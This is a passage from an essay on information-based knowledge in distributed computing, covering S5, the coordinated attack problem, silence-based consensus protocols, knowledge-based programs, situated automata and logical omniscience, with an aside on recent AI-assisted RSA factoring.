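Suppose neither robot can rule out rain. Then for each robot, there is a scenario in which it is raining and the robot is in its present local state. Because the robot never forgets, it made the same initial observation in that scenario as it actually did, so that observation is possible when it rains. By the second assumption, both robots' observations could occur together in the rain, and by the third, the same messages could have followed. So in some scenario it is raining and both robots are in their present local states, which means they could not rule out rain even by pooling all their information.

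This gives a law that S5 does not contain: if the robots' combined information rules out a state of the environment, at least one of them can rule it out alone. Without having the robots exchange further messages, we can use this law to show that Alice's state is impossible. Alice does not know that it is raining, so there is a dry scenario that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. In that scenario, neither she nor Bob knows that it is dry. Since neither can rule out rain, there is also a rainy scenario in which both have the same local states as in the dry one. Alice cannot rule out this scenario either, so what she knows about Bob must be true in it. Since it is raining there, Bob must know that it is raining. But he is in the same local state as in the dry scenario, so he cannot know this.

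When *p* is "the line is up", the third assumption fails, because the state of the line determines whether Bob receives Alice's greeting. The problem remains even if Bob can always reply. Fagin and colleagues show this by giving him a separate line back to Alice that always works, and letting *p* refer only to the line from Alice to Bob. When Bob receives Alice's greeting, he learns that her line is up, and Alice is again in the supposedly impossible state. By using the line, the robots learned its state, which they could not have worked out before the greeting even by pooling their information.

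Forgetting also makes the state possible. Suppose Alice knows that Bob would never forget that *p* is true, but might forget that it is false. Bob sends her a message saying that he knows whether *p* is true, then another saying that he does not know that *p* is false. Alice can conclude that either *p* is true and Bob knows it, or *p* is false and he has forgotten. Fagin and colleagues point out that a machine with finite memory must in general forget, so an analyst of real machines cannot simply assume perfect recall.

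They prove that S5 needs the additional law only if all three assumptions hold. If any one fails, every state of knowledge that S5 allows can occur in some system, so no further laws hold in general. For example, dropping the second assumption allows systems in which exactly one of two sensors can make a certain observation. If the analyst keeps all three assumptions and also assumes that the initial state determines the whole run, knowledge satisfies another axiom as well.

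The results are different for computer networks in which the "environment" is just the initial values of certain variables in the machines. If these machines never forget, their combined local states always determine the environment, so together they know any fact that can be expressed in terms of the environment and the machines' knowledge. This is an additional law about pooled knowledge. If we consider only what individual machines know, S5 is again complete. An analyst therefore has to describe the system before deciding which laws hold.

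### Does the knowledge belong to the program or to the model?

Suppose one analyst assumes an accurate sensor and another allows for errors of one degree. The room is at 17 degrees, and the bit reads "cold". The first analyst concludes that the thermostat knows the room is below 19 degrees, and the second concludes that it does not. They agree about the thermostat's code and memory, and taking it apart would not settle the matter. One might infer that the knowledge belongs to the analysts' models rather than to the thermostat. The textbook seems to support much of this view, since it leaves the set of runs to the designer or analyst and describes the list of basic facts as something outside observers add for their own convenience.

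The natural reply is that the analyst cannot choose the set of runs freely. Halpern derives it from the program's protocol and what he calls its context, which together determine exactly which runs belong to the system. The context consists of the possible initial states, the way the environment behaves, the effect of each combination of actions, and any further conditions that a run must meet. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) likewise considers only sets of runs that result from agents running a program in a given environment. On this account, the two analysts disagree about the sensor. They should test it or read its specification, and at least one of them will have to change their model.

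I find this convincing where people have built the environment to a specification. The thermostat's knowledge depends on something outside the thermostat, but whether a key opens a door also depends on the lock, and nobody concludes that this is a fact about the locksmith's model. The choice of view does not support the objection either. If two analysts say which view they mean, one can be right that the thermostat knows from its history that the room is at exactly 19 degrees, and the other can be right that it does not know this from its current reading.

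The reply is weaker if nobody understands the environment well. Suppose nobody has tested the sensor, and the analyst assumes it is accurate. One day the room is at 19 degrees, the sensor reports 18, and the bit reads "cold". According to the model, the thermostat knows that the room is below 19, which is false. S5 guarantees that whatever a program knows is true, but only in the scenarios the analyst included, and the analyst left this one out. The analyst should now say that the thermostat never had this knowledge, even on the days when the sensor was right. There was a fact about what the thermostat knew, and the analyst was wrong about it. So far, the analyst was only ignorant about a machine, which is no reason to think that the knowledge exists only in the model.

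It is harder to decide which scenarios count as possible. A stray electrical pulse could flip the thermostat's bit, and an analyst who includes this possibility must conclude that the thermostat knows almost nothing about the room. *Communication Modalities* (2024) considers systems in which every agent may be faulty in any way. For every scenario and every agent, there is then another scenario in which the agent is in the same local state but is a "brain in a vat", and none of the events in its record took place. It follows that no agent can ever know that any event took place, even in a run in which all agents work correctly. *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) extends the result to agents with perfect clocks, and shows that an agent in this position also cannot know that another agent is faulty.

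To ascribe any useful knowledge of events to a program, an analyst has to exclude some faults that are conceivable and perhaps physically possible. The protocol does not determine which ones, and a poorly understood environment may have no specification to consult. Observing a single history that the analyst had excluded proves that the set of runs was too small, but no number of uneventful years can prove that it was too large, since a possible fault may never have occurred. If the set is too large, the sender of packet 7 may keep its copy longer than necessary, but if it is too small, the sender may delete a packet that never arrived.

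The objection is therefore right that "The thermostat knows that it is below 19" is incomplete until somebody says which faults are possible, and in some environments the answer depends partly on how much risk the analyst is prepared to ignore. But once that is settled, what the thermostat knows no longer depends on the analyst. An analyst who assumes that the sensor can err by one degree cannot also decide that "cold" lets the thermostat know that the room is below 19.

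## How knowledge limits what a program can do

The main reason to use the word "knows" is that what a program knows limits what it can do. A program that may act only when a condition is true cannot act until it knows that the condition is true. Even if what a program knows is definite, that alone does not justify the word, since an analyst could define any number of properties over the same scenarios.

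*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it refuses her. The bank's rule concerns the state of Alice's account and does not mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid Alice while it was cut off, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because its local state would be the same in both cases.

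### Acting requires knowing

Moses calls the general claim the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. A fact φ is a necessary condition for an action if φ is true in every scenario of the system in which the program performs that action. The principle is then:

> If φ is a necessary condition for an action of program *i*, then K_i φ is also a necessary condition for that action.

To prove this, suppose that *i* performs the action in scenario X, and let Y be any scenario that *i* cannot distinguish from X. Since *i* has the same local state in Y, it performs the action there too. Because φ is true whenever *i* performs the action, φ is true in Y. This holds for every scenario that *i* cannot distinguish from X, so *i* knows φ in X.

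The proof assumes that the program's local state determines whether it performs the action. Moses calls such actions "conscious", though they require no consciousness. If a deterministic program gets a turn at each step, all its actions meet this condition. To see why the condition matters, suppose the cash machine sends a "pay" signal for every customer, but the bank's computer controls a lock on the cash drawer and opens it only for those with good credit. Cash comes out only when the customer's credit is good, but the machine need not know that it is, because the machine's local state does not determine whether cash comes out. The bank's computer determines that, so it must know that the customer's credit is good.

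The principle is also a reason to prefer some views to others. Suppose our packet sender's view contains only its memory and leaves out its program counter. The sender can then delete packet 7 without knowing that the packet arrived, because its action also depends on the program counter. Moses's rule of thumb is that the local state should contain any local information the program may use to choose its actions.

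A program that takes risks does not violate the principle. A Raft follower that acts on the leader's silence will sometimes act while the leader is still running, so a leader crash is not a necessary condition for its action. Moses also applies the principle to courts, arguing that if a court jails only the guilty, its judges must know that the people they jail are guilty. Real courts convict on strong but fallible evidence and sometimes jail the innocent, so the principle does not imply that their judges know this. To rule out such mistakes, a court must not convict on evidence that an innocent person could also fit.

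Moses's main example has four programs in a row, holding the numbers 75, 100, 80 and 90. Program 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Program 2 sends program 1 its number, 100. Program 1 now has the right answer in memory, but it might have received the same message if program 3 held 150 instead of 80. Printing 100 would be wrong in that case, so program 1 must not print yet.

Collecting all the numbers is neither necessary nor sufficient for program 1 to determine the maximum. If the programs pass numbers from right to left, and each passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, a single message of "100" from program 2 is enough. But if there might be a fifth program in the row, even all four numbers are not enough. And if no program can hold a number above 100, program 1 can print as soon as it sees 100. These solutions have little in common except that program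 1 prints a number only when it knows that the number is the maximum.

### Acting in order and acting together

When one program's action depends on another's, the principle can require one program to know what another knows. The lecture slides *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination* (Moses, 2019) give the example of a cheque drawn on a frozen account. Charlie must deposit money before Bob reactivates the account, and Bob must reactivate it before Alice cashes the cheque. Bob therefore has to know that Charlie made the deposit. Alice has to know that Bob reactivated the account, and because he could do so only if he knew of the deposit, she also has to know that he knew of it.

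Simultaneous actions require common knowledge. Everyone in a group knows φ, written Eφ, if each member knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ. The fact φ is common knowledge, written Cφ, if Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on are all true.

Halpern and Moses use a well-known puzzle to show that the levels make a practical difference. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it, because a child who was clean would leave the other with no mud to see. If their father keeps asking whether they can prove that they are muddy, they will keep answering no. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both answer no to his first question and yes to his second, because each reasons that if they were clean, the other would have seen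 no mud and answered yes the first time. Both children already knew what the father announced, but after the announcement each also knows that the other knows it. With *k* muddy children, *k* levels are enough for them to work out that they are muddy.

### The coordinated attack

No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same moment, but either division will lose if it attacks alone. The two generals, A and B, can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses ask how long it will take the generals to coordinate an attack on a night when every messenger happens to get through.

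General A sends "attack at dawn", and General B replies. As with the acknowledgements in the bit-transmission problem, each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender does not know that it arrived. This leaves open whether some number of levels is enough for the generals to attack.

To prove that the generals never attack, we assume that they follow a correct protocol, meaning that neither ever attacks alone. They start with no plan to attack, so neither attacks if no message arrives. Each general's actions depend only on his own history, including the time on his clock if he has one.

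An attack then requires common knowledge of the attack. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". Neither general ever attacks alone, so ψ is a necessary condition for each general's attack, and both generals therefore know ψ in every scenario where it is true. If they are attacking, ψ is true in every scenario that either of them considers possible. Both know ψ in all of those scenarios too, so both know that both know ψ. Repeating this step gives every further level of knowledge, so ψ is common knowledge.

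But messages cannot create common knowledge here. If a fact is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So if a general has the same history at time *t* in two runs, the fact is common knowledge at *t* in both or in neither. Take any run in which a message arrives before *t*, and suppose the last one to arrive went to B. Compare it with a run that is the same until that message was due, but in which the messenger never reaches B and no later messenger gets through before *t*. A receives nothing after that moment in either run, so he has the same history at *t* in both. Whatever is common knowledge at *t* in the original run is therefore also common knowledge at *t* in the new one, where at least one fewer message has arrived. We can remove the remaining messages in the same way, exchanging the roles of A and B where necessary. So a fact can be common knowledge at *t* only if it would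 have been common knowledge at *t* had no messages arrived.

If no messages arrive, the generals do not attack, so ψ is false and cannot be common knowledge. It follows that ψ is not common knowledge in any run, so under every correct protocol the generals never attack, even when every messenger gets through.

The result depends on which runs the system contains. Suppose the enemy could capture at most ten messengers and every other messenger took exactly an hour. Then A could send eleven at once, and the plan would be common knowledge an hour later. Without the limit on losses, the impossibility returns. Halpern and Moses show that the impossibility also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. If messengers are unreliable, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack.

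Even a small uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. In another of their examples, a message from one machine to another arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and does not include the time it was sent. The sender has to wait ε seconds before it knows that the receiver has the message. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was sent just now or ε seconds ago, so it also has to wait ε seconds before it knows that the sender knows this. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the machines never reach common knowledge. They would have common knowledge of the message ε seconds after it was sent if the delay were always exactly ε, or if they shared a clock and the message included the time it was sent.

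Halpern and Moses argue that every practical system has some uncertainty of this kind, so strictly speaking neither machines nor people can ever gain new common knowledge. Databases and armies still coordinate, they argue, because most tasks require less than exact simultaneity. For example, everyone may only need to act within ε seconds of one another, and a weaker form of common knowledge is enough for that. Designers can therefore often manage without the guarantee that the theorem rules out.

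Generals who accept some risk can also attack. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch designed a protocol with *R* rounds of messages in which one general picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in his messages. Each general keeps a count, called his information level, and attacks if he has received the number and his count has reached it. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals can disagree only if the number equals the higher count. If the enemy chooses which messengers to stop without reading the messages, the chance of this is at most 1/*R*, or one in ten after ten rounds. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that the information levels correspond to levels of knowledge about knowledge. Varghese and Lynch had proved that no protocol could reduce the risk below 1/(*R* + 1). The 2026 paper raises this limit to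 1/*R*, which matches the protocol's risk.

### Messages that do not come

A program can also learn from a message that does not arrive. In the row of four programs, suppose that messages take one step and program 1 has a clock. All the programs start at step 0, and each passes a number towards program 1 only if the number is larger than any it has sent before. Program 1 receives "100" from program 2 at step 1. If program 4 held a larger number, that number would reach program 1 by step 3. If nothing more has arrived by then, program 1 knows that 100 is the maximum and can print it.

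Silence carries information only if a message would have arrived had things been different. A Raft leader's silence does not meet this condition, because the network may just be slow. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, study systems where messages always arrive on time but machines can crash. Suppose that machine *j* must send *i* a message unless *j* knows that φ is true. When no message arrives, *i* knows φ if *j* cannot crash; otherwise, *i* knows only that φ is true or *j* has crashed.

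A group of machines can convey a fact by staying silent, which a single unreliable machine cannot do. Suppose that at most *f* machines can crash, and that *f* + 1 machines each have to send machine *i* a message unless they know φ. If *i* hears from none of them, it knows φ, because at least one of them is still working and would have sent a message if it didn't know φ. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir. They prove that *i* can learn another machine *j*'s starting value without a chain of messages from *j* only if more than *f* machines in total have crashed or have already been reached by a chain of messages from *j*.

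They apply this to databases in which *n* machines vote on whether to make a change permanent. A machine may commit to the change only if all of them voted yes, so by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle it must know that they did. In their protocol, STEALTH, every machine that votes yes sends a message to machine 0 in the first round. If machine 0 hears from all the others, it sends messages to *f* of them in the second round. In the third round, these *f* machines and machine 0 stay silent if all is well, and otherwise send everyone an error message. A machine that hears nothing in that round commits.

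With ten machines, of which two may crash, the STEALTH protocol takes three rounds and 11 messages if every machine votes yes and nothing fails. The best earlier protocol with so few messages took 14 rounds, and without using silence the machines would need at least 18 messages. Goren and Moses also prove that no protocol can use fewer than 11 messages in this case, and that finishing in two rounds requires at least 20 messages. If something goes wrong, the machines have to send error messages and run a slower protocol.

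*Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (Goren and Moses, 2019) extends the idea to machines that may misbehave in any way, including by sending false messages. Every machine proposes 0 or 1, and in the first round only those that propose 0 send anything. A machine that receives no messages knows that every correctly working machine proposed 1, so it can decide on 1. If every machine proposes 1 and nothing fails, they reach agreement in one round without sending any messages. In other cases, the method adds one round and at most *n*² bits to whatever fallback protocol the designer uses.

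### Programs that test what they know

Since programs have to know certain facts before they act, a designer can first write a knowledge-based program, which has instructions such as "if K_i φ, then do this". As in the bit-transmission problem, the designer then has to replace each knowledge test with a test of the machine's local state that gives the same answer in every scenario.

Halpern gives the example of a program for spreading a value through a network. Each process that knows the value records it, then sends it to each neighbour unless it knows that the neighbour already knows the value. In a reliable network, a process has to send the value to each neighbour at most once. In a network that loses messages, a process following the same instructions keeps sending the value until it learns, perhaps from an acknowledgement, that the neighbour has it. The program works in both networks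 as long as a message sent repeatedly eventually gets through.

Knowledge-based programs are circular. What a program knows depends on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the program does, and what it does depends on what it knows. Halpern's definition deals with this by starting from a proposed set of runs. The analyst uses this set to decide the result of every test of knowledge, which turns the knowledge-based program into an ordinary one. If the ordinary program generates exactly the proposed set of runs, that set is a solution. A knowledge-based program may have no solution, one, or many.

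A program that controls a lamp illustrates all three cases. The lamp is off at the start of every run, and only the program can turn it on. The program has no sensor, clock or memory, so its local state is the same in every scenario.

Suppose a program's instruction is "if you know that the lamp is off, turn it on". If the program knows that the lamp is off, the lamp must be off in every scenario. But then the program would turn it on at the first step, so it would be on in later scenarios. If the program does not know that the lamp is off, it never acts, so the lamp is off in every scenario, which means the program does know that it is off. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so there is no solution.

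If the instruction is instead "if you do not know that the lamp is off, turn it on", it has more than one solution. In one, the lamp always stays off, so the program knows that it is off and does nothing. In another, the program turns the lamp on at the first step. The lamp is then on in some scenarios, so the program never knows that it is off, and turning it on follows the instruction. The instruction gives no basis for choosing between these solutions.

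Adding a step counter to the program's local state leaves exactly one solution for each instruction. At step 0 the program knows that the lamp is off, because it is off at the start of every run. The original instruction therefore makes the program turn the lamp on, and the changed one makes it leave the lamp off forever. In general, if the local state includes the time and the tests concern only the present, the designer can work out, one step at a time, what the program knows and does. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* describes MCK, a tool that relies on this to automatically turn knowledge-based programs into ordinary ones.

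Halpern also answers a criticism by Sanders, who pointed out that knowledge-based programs lack a property programmers take for granted. An ordinary program that meets a requirement for a range of starting conditions also meets it for any narrower range, but a knowledge-based program may not. In Halpern's example, processes 1, 2 and 3 are in a row, and process 2 has to pass process 1's value on to process 3. If we keep only the starting conditions in which process 3 already has the same value as process 1, process 2 knows that process 3 knows the value and never sends the message. Halpern replies that there was no reason to preserve an unnecessary message, and that everyone still gets the value, as required.

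The muddy children puzzle shows that extra information can do harm. If the father says that the first child is muddy, instead of saying that at least one child is, he gives the children more information. But the first child will now answer yes whatever the second child's forehead looks like, so the second child learns nothing from the answer and never finds out that their own forehead is muddy too. Halpern is right that this is a fact about the children, not a flaw in the notation. Designers may therefore have to recheck a knowledge-based program after adding an assumption that looks harmless.

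### Protocols derived from knowledge

The approach has worked best on protocols for reaching agreement. Suppose *n* machines each start with 0 or 1 and exchange messages in rounds, and at most *t* can crash. The machines that keep working must all decide on the same value, one that at least one machine started with.

In a simple solution, every machine sends everything it has learned to all the others in every round. A machine decides on 0 as soon as it knows that some machine started with 0, and on 1 if it still knows of no 0 after *t* + 1 rounds. This wait is long enough because, for one machine to know of a 0 while another knows of none, at least as many machines must have crashed as rounds have passed.

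In his 2019 slides, Moses uses the Knowledge of Preconditions principle to work out when a machine can decide on 1 sooner. Any working machine that knows of a 0 decides on 0, so no machine may decide on 1 while another working machine knows of a 0. By the principle, a machine that decides on 1 must know that no working machine knows of a 0. The protocol OPT0, which Moses published with Armando Castañeda and Yannai Gonczarowski in 2014, lets a machine decide on 1 as soon as it knows this. If all the machines start with 1 and none crashes, they decide after one round instead of *t* + 1. Moses and his co-authors proved that no other protocol always decides at least as early and sometimes earlier. A machine running OPT0 only has to check whether a 0 could have reached a working machine through a chain of machines it has not heard from, one for each round.

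If the machines must decide in the same round, they need common knowledge that some machine started with the chosen value. They can attain it because the model assumes synchronised rounds and limits the number of crashes. Cynthia Dwork and Moses used this to design a protocol that decides as early as any protocol can, whatever information that protocol's machines exchange. In *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, van der Meyden (2025) considers machines that exchange less information to save time and memory. He proves that, under certain conditions, the knowledge-based program for this task still yields a protocol that is optimal among protocols that exchange the same information.

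In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to FloodSet, a textbook protocol for *n* machines, of which up to *t* may crash. The machines send each other the set of starting values they have seen, and decide after *t* + 1 rounds. At least one of those rounds must be free of crashes, and after such a round all working machines have the same set. Alpturer and colleagues prove that the machines can stop after *n* − 1 rounds if that is sooner. For example, three machines, of which two may crash, need two rounds instead of three. MCK had found this case automatically, but it can only check small systems, so the general result needed a proof by hand.

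The Dwork–Moses protocol can stop earlier because it takes account of "wasted" crashes. Crashes delay agreement longest when they happen one per round. Suppose up to five of twenty machines may crash, so that FloodSet takes six rounds. If three crashes are detected in the first round, two of them are wasted, and the machines can decide after four rounds. Alpturer and colleagues designed SendWaste, a protocol with smaller messages, in which the machines exchange only the values they have seen and an estimate of the waste.

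| Protocol | When it decides | Computation per round grows with | Message size grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet, improved | After *t* + 1 or *n* − 1 rounds, whichever is fewer | *n* | Constant |
| SendWaste | At most one round after Dwork–Moses | *n* | Constant |
| Dwork–Moses | As early as any protocol can | *n* × *t* | *t* |

### Proofs without the word "know"

One can object that none of this requires talk of knowledge. Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979 that the coordinated attack is impossible, and their proof does not mention what the generals know. It shows that if both generals attack in one scenario, only one of them attacks in some other scenario. Any of these proofs also remains valid without the word "knows" if we replace K_i φ with its definition, which is a statement about all the scenarios in which *i* has the same local state.

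We can describe a program without using the word "knowledge", but the limits on what it can do remain. Moses says the need for common knowledge is "not due to our formalism"; the formalism only makes it visible. A designer who never mentions knowledge must still ensure that the cash machine pays only in local states that rule out bad credit.

The evidence on whether the word "know" is useful is mixed. Halpern reports that he and a colleague used knowledge-based programs to derive protocols for sending a sequence of bits over a faulty line, but all of these were variants of existing protocols. He concedes that this example is not convincing by itself and considers the new optimal agreement protocols better evidence. OPT0 supports his view, because its rule is that a machine must know that no working machine knows of a 0 before it decides on 1. Written out in full, the rule is a statement about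 all the scenarios that fit one machine's information and, for each of these, all the scenarios that fit every other working machine's. A designer could have found the rule in that form, but it is much easier to find by asking what the machine has to know.

The word "know" also fits the way people explain their own actions. A bank clerk who cannot reach the bank's records would refuse Alice too, and would explain that he did not know whether she had the money. The same explanation is true of the cash machine because, like the clerk, it did not have the information to follow a rule that would pay Alice unless that rule would also pay someone whose account was empty.

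## Information a program holds and information it can use

The cash machine refused Alice because it had no information about her account. Suppose instead that the bank had sent it an encrypted copy of her record, but the machine lacked the key. With many kinds of encryption, only one record could have produced that encrypted text. Alice's credit is then good in every scenario that fits the machine's local state, so by the definition the machine knows that her credit is good. It still cannot follow a rule to pay customers with good credit, because it cannot work out from the encrypted text whether her credit is good.

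"Program *i* knows φ" can therefore mean at least three things:

- *i*'s state carries the information that φ, which is all that information-based knowledge requires;
- *i* stores φ as a statement;
- *i* can compute that φ is true from what it stores.

A program knows a fact explicitly only if it stores the fact or can compute it. The thermostat's bit carries the information that the room is below 19 degrees, but the thermostat stores no statement about the room. If someone types a wrong address into a database, the database stores a statement but does not carry the corresponding information. A program that holds a number and has a division routine can compute whether 7 divides the number, even if it has never stored the answer.

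### A circuit that stores no sentences

In the 1980s, AI researchers who said that a machine knew a fact usually meant that it stored the fact. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, describes this view. A machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if that sentence follows, by the rules of some logic, from others the machine encodes. He contrasts this with the situated-automata approach, in which knowledge is a relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment over time. In this approach, the analyst uses logic to describe the machine from outside. Fagin and colleagues drew the same distinction in 1986, between information that a machine stores in data structures and information that its state carries, and their definition of knowledge concerns the second.

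Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling turned this idea into a way of building machines. In *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they point out that a machine's knowledge can obey all the laws of S5 even if the machine stores no formulas. They treat the machine's components, down to single logic gates, as separate agents and trace how information flows from one to another.

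A page from a 1994 survey of agent designs, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, describes two programs that produce such machines. The first, Ruler, produces the part that perceives. In an example of Kaelbling's, the programmer gives Ruler three statements:

- whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining;
- whenever it is raining, the ground is wet;
- once wet, the ground does not dry until the sun comes out.

The programmer also specifies what the output should mean: if the output bit is on, the ground is wet. Ruler then produces a circuit for which this is true.

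If bit 1 is the only input, such a circuit could be a plain wire from bit 1 to the output. The output has to turn off when the rain stops, since the sun may have come out. With a second input that is on whenever the sun is out, the circuit can turn its output on either when bit 1 is on or when the output was on one step earlier and the sun bit is off. This takes three gates and a delay that holds the previous output.

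If the output is initially off, the ground is wet whenever the output is on. Either bit 1 is on, which means it is raining and the ground is wet, or the ground was wet one step earlier and has stayed wet because there has been no sun. When it is on, the output therefore carries the information that the ground is wet, even hours after the rain. It does not carry the information that it is raining, but the wire from bit 1 does whenever that wire is on. No part of the circuit states that rain makes the ground wet. Ruler needed that sentence to design the circuit, but the circuit runs without it.

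The second program, Gapps, does the same for action. The programmer supplies a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and Gapps generates a program that translates into a circuit for achieving the goal. All symbol manipulation happens before the machine runs, so a designer can prove how long the machine will take to respond.

### The case for stored sentences

A circuit of this kind answers only the questions its designer chose. A user cannot tell it that a gardener has watered the lawn, or ask it whether the path is slippery, because it has no input for either. A program that stores sentences can accept new ones and combine them in ways nobody planned.

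Kurt Konolige's deduction model, from 1986, describes such programs. As Halpern, Moses and Vardi summarise it in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, an agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it knows whatever it can derive from the base set with the rules. The rules may be too weak to derive everything that follows. Suppose an agent stores "if the line is down, the lamp is red" and "the lamp is not red", and its only rule lets it derive "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". The two stored sentences imply that the line is not down, but the agent cannot derive this. It therefore does not know it on Konolige's account, though it does on the information-based account, provided that it stores these sentences only in scenarios in which they are true.

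Hector Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief addresses how long it can take to derive a sentence. Ideally, a program that answers questions from what people have told it would say "yes" whenever that answer follows from what they said. But nobody has found a method that does this quickly for every question, even in the simplest kind of logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and "if". Levesque defined explicit belief so that, for sentences in a certain standard form, a program can quickly check whether believing one implies believing another. If it does, the second sentence follows from the first, but the reverse does not always hold. A program that uses this test therefore never wrongly answers "yes", but it sometimes fails to answer a question that its stored sentences settle.

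The information-based notion is still needed when a program stores sentences. If a sender's memory contains the sentence "packet 7 arrived", the designer still has to check whether the sender could have stored it without the packet having arrived, which depends on the scenarios that fit the sender's local state. The sender can safely delete its copy of the packet only if this could not have happened, and in that case it also knows, in the information-based sense, that the packet arrived.

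### What a program knows about the number 8633

Suppose a program's local state is just the number 8633, whose prime factors are 89 and 97. In every scenario in which the program has this state, the number it holds has these factors. By the definition, the program therefore knows that the prime factors of its number are 89 and 97, whether or not it contains any code for arithmetic. (The equation 89 × 97 = 8633 is true in every scenario of every system, so even the thermostat knows that. The thermostat does not hold the number, so it has no such knowledge about what the program holds.)

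A program that can divide will easily find the factors of 8633. It has to try only the primes up to the square root, which is just under 93. There are 24 of these, and the last one, 89, is a factor.

Longer numbers are much harder to factor, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on this. Each user publishes a number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored a 270-digit challenge number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. According to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years, equivalent to about 1,100 processors running throughout. By the information-based definition, every computer that had ever stored this number already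 knew its factors.

It is unclear how long such a number must be before factoring it is infeasible. The number that Weis factored has 896 binary digits. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that numbers of 2,048 binary digits remained secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which methods were affected. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already rejected a rumour that an AI company had a practical, fast method of factoring. Nobody has publicly factored an RSA number of 2,048 binary digits, but it would be rash to assume that nobody can. The point about knowledge does not depend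 on how long the number must be, because a program without code for arithmetic cannot factor even 8633.

### The objection from logical omniscience

Hintikka and others saw early on that accounts of this kind ascribe too much knowledge. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace the problem to two laws: an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, and it knows every logical truth. As an objection to information-based knowledge, the argument runs:

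1. By the definition, a program knows whatever is true in every scenario that fits its local state.
2. If certain facts are true in all those scenarios, everything that follows from them is true there too.
3. So a program knows every logical consequence of what it knows.
4. Programs are often unable to work out such a consequence or use it in any way.
5. Nothing can know a fact that it is unable to work out or use.
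6. So the definition ascribes knowledge to programs that do not have it.

The third step is a law of S5, and the example of the program that holds 8633 but cannot divide establishes the fourth. The dispute is therefore about whether knowledge requires ability.

The usual reply is that this notion of knowledge is external. Fagin and colleagues say that it is a tool for the system designer and that a process cannot answer questions based on it. Assuming logical omniscience even helps a designer who wants to find out what is impossible. When the definition implies that a general does not know that his messenger arrived, no algorithm could help him find out, because he lacks the necessary information. If the definition took the general's abilities into account, a proof of his ignorance would leave open whether a cleverer general could have worked out that the messenger arrived.

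The reply is less satisfactory when the designer wants a program to do something. "The program knows φ" implies only that the program has the information. Somebody still has to find a practical test of the program's local state that shows whether it knows φ. The designer can sometimes do the hard reasoning in advance, as with Ruler, but sometimes the test is too slow. Halpern and Pucella cite a 1988 result by Moses and Mark Tuttle, which shows that machines in a distributed system sometimes need knowledge for the best possible performance that no program can compute in a reasonable time, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

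The reply fails altogether in cryptography. Suppose Eve intercepts a message encrypted with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but which does not reveal how to decrypt them. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the encrypted text contains all the information about the original message. Eve therefore knows the original message in the information-based sense, although this is probably of no practical use to her. A designer who considers only what Eve knows in this sense cannot distinguish a secure encryption method from a broken one.

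Recent warnings about encryption show why it matters whether someone who holds information can also use it. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators of sensitive systems to change their encryption methods immediately. Its advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they had a method. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Finding these weaknesses added no information to the messages anyone had already intercepted, but it may have changed who could read them.

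Most researchers who wanted to describe the information an agent can use therefore kept K_i φ as "implicit" knowledge and defined a narrower notion.

### Awareness and impossible worlds

The simplest way to avoid omniscience is to list the statements that a program knows in each scenario. The analyst can leave any consequence of those statements off the list. But the analyst has to know what the program knows before writing the list, so the list cannot help anyone find that out.

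In 1988, Fagin and Halpern proposed using a list only to limit which known facts count as explicit knowledge. For each scenario, the analyst lists the statements that program *i* is aware of. Program *i* explicitly knows φ if K_i φ is true and φ is on the list. The list for a program that holds 8633 might include "the number is odd" but not "89 is a factor of the number". The program would then know explicitly that the number is odd, but know only implicitly that 89 is a factor.

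This works well when an agent lacks a concept. For example, a monitoring program that has no name for a machine added last week is unaware of every statement about that machine. The analyst can write this rule once, and it determines the whole list. Halpern and Pucella note that all the standard economic models of unawareness are of this kind.

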